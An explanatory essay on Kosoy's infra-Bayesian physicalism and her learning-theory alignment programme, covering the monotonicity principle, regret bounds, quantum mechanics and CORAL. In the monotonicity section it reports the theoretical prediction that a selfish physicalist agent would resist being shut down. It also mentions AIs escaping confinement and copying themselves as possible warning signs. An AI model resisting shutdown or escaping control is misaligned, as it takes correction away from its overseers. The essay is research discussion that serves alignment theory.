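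This deals with the towel problem, because a hypothesis under which physics changes when the camera goes dark now needs a very long description to specify the camera in physical terms. The agent's origins also make sense, since a theory can now predict that its program will come to run, and the agent can more or less ignore universes where the program never runs. The simulators lose the advantage of a short bridge rule, because the hypothesis that the agent is in our universe no longer needs a long one. Kosoy only conjectured that this is enough to stop the attack.

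### Which memories count

To evaluate a policy, the agent supposes that its program follows that policy and considers the worst case, as before. In the simplest version, the agent supposes that the program follows the policy on every possible input, as in updateless decision theory. Kosoy told Filan that such an agent could never learn. Somebody might be running its program with an invented history, so it could never rely on its memories, and without them it would have no evidence.

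Kosoy and Appel therefore hold the agent responsible only for choices that follow from a real memory. A memory is real if the universe ran the program at every earlier point in the remembered history, and the program chose the actions it remembers. If someone starts the program with a memory of five steps but never ran the first three, the agent treats whatever that copy does as an outside event. The agent also has a computer for running experiments, and it takes responsibility only in histories where the computer has given correct answers.

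Filan asked whether sleep or a general anaesthetic would break the continuity. Kosoy said it wouldn't, because the continuity is logical rather than physical and requires only that the sequence of observations and actions resume where it stopped.

The rule makes learning possible by assumption. A copy that wakes up with false memories still follows the agent's policy, but the agent chose that policy without considering what such copies would do. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the definition tentative and supports it with one result, that the agent's choices on impossible histories make no difference. The post proves no limits on the agent's losses, though Kosoy expected simple ones to follow. For example, if an experiment can show which universe the agent is in without adding to its losses, the agent should do as well as if it had known from the start.

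### Copies, simulations and what the agent can want

Filan noticed that the red-room test gives the same answer whether a universe contains one copy of the agent or ten. Someone who counts copies would favour the universe with ten copies by ten to one, other things being equal, while the physicalist agent favours neither. Kosoy agreed, and said that the number of copies isn't well defined. Two servers in different rooms that run the same AI look like two copies, and perhaps they still do when they stand side by side. But she saw no principled way to decide whether a computer also counts as two copies if it calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or if it has thicker wires. Differences in what the copies see do count. A universe can run the agent with a red room as input and also with a green room, and it then contains two copies that see different things.

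The thick wires show that the number of copies is vague in borderline cases, but many useful quantities are vague in the same way. Nobody can say exactly how many clouds are in the sky, yet some days are cloudier than others. So the argument gives a reason to want a theory that doesn't count copies, but it doesn't show that ten servers in ten cities are no different from one.

The agent's values also depend only on computations, meaning which programs are running and what they output. This lets it care about things it will never observe, such as the suffering of a distant stranger, whereas the standard Cartesian model attaches rewards only to observations. A selfish agent wants the universe to run its own program with pleasant inputs, such as Kosoy's examples of a nice bath and tasty food. A more generous agent wants the universe to run other people's programs with similar inputs, or to run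 a certain kind of society.

Filan asked whether the agent could care about physics itself, for example by wanting chairs if the world is classical and sofas if it is quantum. Kosoy said the agent can't have a preference like this because it doesn't distinguish between a thing and a simulation of it. Filan then described a quantum universe with a computer that simulates a classical world, and a classical universe with a computer that simulates a quantum one. The agent can't value these two universes differently.

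This restriction exists because each hypothesis describes physics in its own terms, and "paperclip" is not a term of quantum field theory. A hypothesis about quantum fields would need a rule for identifying paperclips in them, which would be another bridge rule with the same weaknesses. Kosoy's physicalist paperclip maximizer instead starts from some model of physics in which paperclips are easy to define, and wants the universe to run computations in which that model contains many paperclips.

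Kosoy said that one might find this objectionable or liberating, since it removes the question of whether we live in a simulation. But it is awkward for anyone who wants real paperclips, because a simulation of a world full of them would do just as well. Running the simulation once would be enough, since copies don't count.

### Why the agent can't want a program to stop

Kosoy herself raised the oddest restriction, the monotonicity principle, and called it the "most controversial" part of the framework. It means that a physicalist agent can never prefer that a program not run. Filan gave the example of two programs, one a happy man enjoying his life and the other a person who wishes they didn't exist. The agent can't welcome the first and object to the second.

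This follows from how the bridge transform works. In the example with states x and y, the program runs with probability *at least* 0.6, with no upper limit below 1. A more detailed description of the universe may always exist, and it may reveal more programs. Kosoy's example was people suffering inside some structure smaller than quantum fields. The agent can therefore be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't.

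Suppose the program in the example is a person in agony, and the agent could make states x and y equally likely whatever the program outputs. The lower limit would fall from 0.6 to 0. An agent that goes by the worst case looks at the upper limit, which is 1 either way, so it would be indifferent to the change. If the program were a happy person, the worst case would be the lower limit, and the agent would prefer to keep it at 0.6. A loss function can still penalize the agony, but *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proves that the agent will act as if it had a different loss function, in which each outcome is as bad as the worst outcome with at least as much running.

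When a reader asked for an explanation without symbols, Kosoy described an agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Its worst outcome must be seeing neither, and its best must be seeing both. It may prefer red alone to green alone, but seeing green as well as red can never be worse than seeing only red. More generally, the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, and no additional world can be bad on balance. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome, which Kosoy and Appel note is a reason to expect such an agent to resist being shut down.

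When the reader objected that people can easily imagine fates worse than death, Kosoy replied that she didn't know how to model people in this framework. The post lists four possibilities, starting with the one she and Appel found most plausible:

- People aren't perfect physicalists, since nothing in their evolution required them to be.
- Something is wrong with the theory.
- Nobody can be certain that death is the end, so people who prefer death to torture give some weight to an afterlife.
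- The principle is correct, and we should accept it.

The third seems weak, because a person can prefer death to torture without expecting anything after death. About a year later, Kosoy wrote that monotonicity was still the strongest objection to the theory, and that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange.

David Matolcsi thinks the problem arises in infra-Bayesianism even without physicalism. In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, he assumes only that torturing many identical copies of a person is less than proportionally worse than torturing one. He then imagines offering an infra-Bayesian agent a deal in which it creates a person and tortures him for a hundred years, and a child gets an ice cream in return. The agent assumes the worst about whatever it hasn't observed, such as the insides of quarks, so it assumes they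 already contain vast numbers of copies of this torture, and one more would make things almost no worse. It also assumes there are no hidden ice creams, because those would be good, so the child's ice cream counts in full and the agent accepts the deal.

Kosoy replied in a comment, correctly, that this follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything at all to be simulated somewhere. An ordinary infra-Bayesian agent that gives 1% of its prior to a hypothesis with no hidden torture counts the new torture at 1% of its full weight, which is still far worse than a missed ice cream. Kosoy had given the same kind of answer about the man who didn't want to plan around having a stroke. That answer doesn't work for a physicalist agent, because the bridge transform adds the possibility of hidden programs to every hypothesis. So Matolcsi overstates the case against infra-Bayesianism in general,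 but his example applies to the 2021 version of physicalism.

Kosoy and Appel allowed for hidden programs so that when a hypothesis becomes more precise, the agent's beliefs about which programs are running can only narrow. In her reply to Matolcsi, Kosoy conjectured that this property matters for learning, but said that nobody knew whether it was necessary.

Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives up this property. The post, which credits Kosoy with all the mathematics, replaces the original bridge transform with a "conservative" one. Roughly, the new transform starts from the accounts in which as little is running as the physics allows. In the example with states x and y, every full probability distribution it permits has the program running with probability exactly 0.6, where the old version allowed anything from 0.6 to 1. The agent can now be confident that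 a program isn't running, so it can want to keep the program from running. For instance, it could use rough rules to predict how a person would react to torture, and refuse to run the detailed simulation that would amount to torturing them. A selfish agent with several copies also has more freedom in what it values, whereas the loss function in the 2021 post considered only the best-off copy.

Ogren illustrates the drawback with a counterexample in a footnote. It has one program with two possible outputs, 1 and 2, and a universe with only one possible state. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program isn't running, because the universe looks the same whichever output the program gives. If the agent's hypothesis also rules out output 2, the conservative transform leads it to conclude that the program *is* running, though nothing physical has changed. More precise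 knowledge has introduced a possibility that the agent had excluded.

Kosoy and Appel had already described nearly the same workaround in 2021. They called it easy but expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Ogren doesn't settle whether it does, and calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap in physicalism. Specifically, physicalism lacks a regret bound, a proved limit on how much a physicalist agent loses by not knowing from the start which hypothesis is true.

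## The research programme behind the interviews

Proving regret bounds is a central task of the learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy's programme for a mathematical theory of agents and alignment built on learning theory. She explained the agenda to a general audience in an interview with Will Petillo. The interview took place between October 2023 and May 2024, since she mentions the war in Israel and describes a paper that came out in May 2024 as forthcoming. She uses "agent" to mean a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it belongs to, and uses them to make long-term plans. She wants to turn this description into a formal definition that covers people and hypothetical aliens as well as AI, and to work out what follows from it.

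### What AIXI leaves out

The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect agent. AIXI predicts using Solomonoff induction and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because its hypotheses include every program and no general method can tell which programs ever stop. It would also be very unsafe, since nothing in the definition makes its reward match what people want.

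Kosoy tries to supply what AIXI lacks. Infra-Bayesianism is her answer to non-realizability, and physicalism to the weight AIXI gives to whatever is simple from its own point of view. Nobody yet has the "frugal universal prior" that she told Petillo the theory also needs, which would be rich enough to describe the real world but structured enough for an efficient algorithm to learn from.

She described three ways the finished theory could make AI safer. Researchers might develop a theory of deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, and combine it with the theory of agents to prove things about real systems. They might design new algorithms that they understand from the start. Or they might reason by analogy, building a practical AI that imitates a provably aligned toy algorithm. The designers of deep Q-learning did something similar when they adapted simple Q-learning, which has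 a good theory, into an algorithm with little theory behind it.

Petillo asked why anyone should work on the theory in advance when researchers could collect data on the systems people use, look for patterns, and revise their theories when new data contradict them. Kosoy answered that researchers can't trust a trend to continue beyond the data without a theory that explains it, because behaviour may change abruptly or developers may switch to a different kind of algorithm. She added that trial and error works while people can recover from their mistakes, but not if a mistake kills everyone.

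Petillo then compared AI with climate change, where people can point to smaller disasters and temperature records as evidence of worse to come. Kosoy replied that climate scientists also have physics, which explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet. AI researchers, she said, are more like someone who has noticed the correlation but can't explain it. In her view, obvious evidence of danger, such as AIs breaking out of confinement, hacking computers and copying themselves, would appear only when it was almost too late.

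This is a good argument that data alone won't settle the matter, but it doesn't show that mathematics can. Kosoy said algorithms are mathematical objects, and that existing knowledge of physics and other sciences may be enough to answer the remaining questions. Yet she explained that neural networks provably can't learn from arbitrary data, even when they could represent the right answer perfectly. They succeed in practice because the real world has general properties that nobody has described, and finding those will surely take experiments. She wanted theorists and experimenters to work together, and thought theory was the neglected side.

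Theory also takes time to develop, and Kosoy thought then that "multiple decades" remained before AI would pose an existential risk. This is partly why she didn't follow the Machine Intelligence Research Institute when it turned from mathematics to policy. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) report in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that they proved a regret bound mostly by themselves, and that by October 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had used their notes to find a substantially better one. This makes several more decades harder to count on, though it doesn't show when AI will become dangerous. It also suggests that the theory could be finished sooner than she expected.

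### Napoleon's schoolteacher

David Matolcsi, who devised the ice cream example, spent three and a half months on infra-Bayesianism as a fellow in a training programme where Kosoy was a mentor. In 2023 he published a mostly critical review. He used chess to explain the case for studying ideal agents. It is hard to work out from AlphaZero's neurons how it would respond to the scholar's mate, a well-known four-move trap. Minimax, the ideal algorithm that searches every line of play, provably avoids the trap, and AlphaZero is close enough to minimax that one can expect it to avoid the trap too.

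Matolcsi doubts that the first dangerous AIs will be close enough to any ideal for this to work. He imagines something about as capable as Napoleon and the weapons designer Edward Teller combined, and able to copy itself on an immense scale. He argues that knowing the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents wouldn't have helped British generals predict Napoleon's movements, or helped Napoleon's schoolteacher raise him to be peaceful. Kosoy guessed that it would still be useful to think of real systems as approximately infra-Bayesian.

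The objection is most damaging to Kosoy's hope of explaining deep learning systems through ideal agents. It matters less if developers build an AI from the theory, because they can then make it resemble the ideal. Matolcsi replies that AI will transform the world before anyone has a training method they understand.

He also found surprisingly few results, although he thought the output was impressive for two people working on hard problems. He advised newcomers to try the problems their own way before spending months on the formalism. Most of the papers Kosoy had promised on AXRP had not yet appeared.

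### The regret bounds arrive

In 2021, Kosoy told Filan that the first paper would probably prove regret bounds for bandits or Markov decision processes. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees the reward it yields. A Markov decision process adds a state that changes with the agent's actions, like the position in a game.

The work on bandits came first, in Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). Each arm has a credal set that the agent doesn't know, and in every round an adversary picks any distribution from the chosen arm's set. The thesis proves a regret bound for hypotheses of a certain linear form. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) tightens this bound so that it grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis space rather than to its square.

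The same paper covers robust Markov decision processes, in which each combination of state and action has a set of distributions over what happens next. The agent plays T episodes of H steps each, with S possible states and A possible actions. Its regret is the difference between two totals: what it could have guaranteed itself by knowing the sets from the start, and what it earns on average while learning them. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm keeps the regret to at most about

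H · √(S³ · A · T),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Since this grows only with the square root of T, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero, and four times as many episodes halve it. The best earlier bound grew as T to the power 2/3, which takes eight times as many.

Even for a tiny world with 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, the bound is still large, at about 158 · √T if the omitted factors equal 1. The theorem assumes that nature can always hold the agent's expected future reward in an episode to 1 or less, so the agent could never have guaranteed itself more than 1 per episode. The bound is therefore uninformative until about 25,000 episodes have passed, and it guarantees an average loss below 0.1 only after about 2.5 million. An agent may learn much faster than this worst-case guarantee.

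Part of the method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. Another bettor makes money whenever the market's reward forecasts are too high. The algorithm sets the odds to keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so none of them can keep winning forever. The forecasts must therefore come to fit the true hypothesis, and they can't stay too optimistic. A second part of the algorithm uses the forecasts to choose actions that either earn a good reward or help tell the hypotheses apart.

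The bound also supports Kosoy's claim that her agents are pessimistic only about what they can't learn. Several hypotheses may be true at once, some more informative than others, and low regret on all of them means the agent does about as well as the most favourable one guarantees. But each episode starts afresh, so the theorem doesn't cover mistakes that last. It also assumes that the agent sees which state it is in, whereas counterfactual mugging needs a model in which part of the state is hidden, as Kosoy wrote in a comment under Matolcsi's review. Nobody had yet proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for that case, though she thought it very likely that one existed.

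In the same discussion she took a firmer position on the transparent boxes, where her agents had failed because nothing tests Omega's prediction. She now leaned towards saying that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed there. An agent that observes something its hypothesis ruled out has to abandon the hypothesis, or it could never learn. She then corrected herself about physicalist agents, saying that they would take one box in a simple repeated version of the game.

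### Which of these agents could run?

In 2022, Filan asked whether anyone could compute what such an agent would do, or whether it would be uncomputable like AIXI. Kosoy said this depends on the prior, as it does for ordinary reinforcement learning, and that the general question was wide open. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't efficient, and they left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows, can achieve a similar bound for robust decision processes. An efficient algorithm exists for a related two-player game, but it requires the player to see the opponent's moves. In a robust decision process the opponent is nature, and the agent can't normally see which distribution nature picked.

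Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm for one type of bandit, with regret that grows as √T over T rounds. The arms and the outcomes each form a ball (a solid sphere in any number of dimensions), and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. Their original method played each arm for a fixed number of rounds, and its regret grew as T^(2/3). The improved method stops playing an arm as soon as the results differ too much from the method's estimates.

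Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means no efficient algorithm exists unless the P ≠ NP conjecture is false. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of possibilities. Finding the best arm is then hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is hard. Efficient infra-Bayesian learning is therefore possible, but a useful prior will need a lot of special structure.

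### Agents that learn about each other

Kosoy's list in 2021 also included games. If each player's hypotheses must contain an exact model of the other, the players usually can't both be right. An infra-Bayesian agent needs only a partial description of its opponent. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, it plays optimally almost by definition, because it assumes an adversary.

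For other games, Kosoy believed one could prove that infra-Bayesian agents converge to rationalizable strategies. These are strategies that make sense for a player who assumes that the others are also playing sensibly. Suppose you can take 2 points for certain, or gamble and get 5 if your opponent plays left and nothing if they play right. A maximin player takes the 2 points. But if playing right is always worse for your opponent, a rational opponent won't do it, and an agent that learns this can safely gamble. Kosoy expected a guarantee of this kind, with the worst case taken only over rationalizable strategies.

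Appel and Kosoy's bound covers the zero-sum case, since a robust decision process is equivalent to a zero-sum game against nature. The wider difficulty is the grain of truth problem. Alice and Bob may each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class, but the best way to learn against that class may lie outside it, in which case at least one of them is wrong. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak still described finding a general and natural class without this defect as an open problem.

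Kosoy also conjectured to Filan that physicalist agents in the same universe would have to agree. By Aumann's agreement theorem, two Bayesians with the same prior can't knowingly continue to disagree. Cartesian agents don't really share a prior, because each one's prior is defined from its own point of view. An AI taken in by simulators is an extreme case, because it has the same evidence as its makers but concludes that it lives in a simulation. Kosoy hoped that physicalism would rule out failures of this kind. Her claim that physicalism defeats the simulators is itself a conjecture, and it relies on the conjecture that physicalists must agree.

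### One universe or many?

Kosoy thought quantum mechanics would be a good test of physicalism, because the long confusion over what it means suggested to her that people don't understand how observers fit into the world. The Born rule gives the probability of each result when someone measures a quantity such as a particle's position or its momentum. Nobody can measure both at once, and the rule gives no joint probability for the two results.

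In Kosoy's proposal, the universe measures every quantity. Each result obeys the Born rule, and the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about how the results are correlated. Under the monotonicity principle, the worst case is the one in which the fewest programs run. The agent therefore acts as if the universe ran as few computations as the Born rule allows. Kosoy believed that this reproduces the usual predictions with a single universe and no branching worlds, unless you perform Schrödinger's cat experiment on yourself. She had sketched a proof but had worked out only some simple cases in detail.

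Filan pointed out that a known theorem rules out any theory that combines single outcomes, quantum probabilities and an underlying reality in which influences never travel faster than light. He asked whether Kosoy was giving up locality, the ban on such influences. She said "absolutely," but that as far as she could tell, the proposal was still compatible with special relativity. The de Broglie–Bohm interpretation also gives up locality, but it is not compatible with special relativity.

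Gergely Szucs later worked out a simplified version in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, with Kosoy contributing several of the core ideas. His agent records its observations on a memory tape, and agent and environment evolve together by the laws of quantum mechanics. He compared the results with the Copenhagen interpretation, in which each observation collapses the quantum state to a single outcome. He gives counterexamples showing that the two don't agree exactly on how likely it is that no copy of the agent sees a given series of observations, and that there isn't always just one copy. He thinks the two may agree, and there may be just one copy, in the limit where the agent has very many possible actions.

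He did prove a weaker connection. If the Born rule makes a set of observations very likely, the agent can be nearly certain, even after allowing for its Knightian uncertainty, that some copy of it sees them. If the Born rule makes them very unlikely, the agent has almost no assurance that any copy does. Szucs concluded that the theory is a form of many-worlds interpretation, but one that assigns meaningful probabilities to the branches. Kosoy had told Filan, "there's no multiverse here." She has since said that the theory passes the test at least to a first approximation, which is fair for the statistics, but the theory doesn't in general produce a single universe.

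### Finding the user

Kosoy's most direct proposal for alignment is Physicalist Superimitation, in which an AI learns its user's values and acts on them. She described it to Petillo as "on steroids" inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which an AI infers what people want from what they do. Simple versions of that method assume that people have perfect knowledge and always act on it perfectly. They also need someone to specify which signals count as the person's behaviour, and the AI might take control of those signals.

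Her version treats a person as a program that the universe is running. The AI uses the bridge transform to find which programs are running, identifies those that are agents, and picks out its user from causal relationships. It then infers the user's values from the whole computation, including thoughts that never lead to action, and allows for people learning imperfectly as they go. Kosoy said that this also addresses several other problems, including an AI that manipulates people into wanting something else.

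Kosoy called the proposal "semi-formal." It also shares the problems of infra-Bayesian physicalism. An AI would need a model of people to learn their values this way, and she had been unsure how to build one because of the monotonicity principle. Ogren's version of physicalism drops the principle but still lacks a learning theory.

### CORAL

Kosoy and Appel now work on the agenda at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, or CORAL. Kosoy leads its research and is also doing a PhD on the same work at the Technion in Israel. The group applied for money to hire a third researcher for about a year through Manifund, a website where donors fund projects. In the application, Kosoy, in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists three main areas of research:

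- Compositional learning theory asks how algorithms can learn faster by exploiting the fact that the world is made of parts. It might explain why deep learning works.
- The theory of metacognitive agents deals with agents that reason about their own thinking, improve themselves and avoid irreversible mistakes.
- Work on multi-agency uses infra-Bayesianism to get around the grain of truth problem.

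CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery. The Manifund application raised nothing. By October 2026, however, Vinayak Pathak was a member of CORAL and was publishing with Kosoy, with support from the British agency and the American funder Coefficient Giving.
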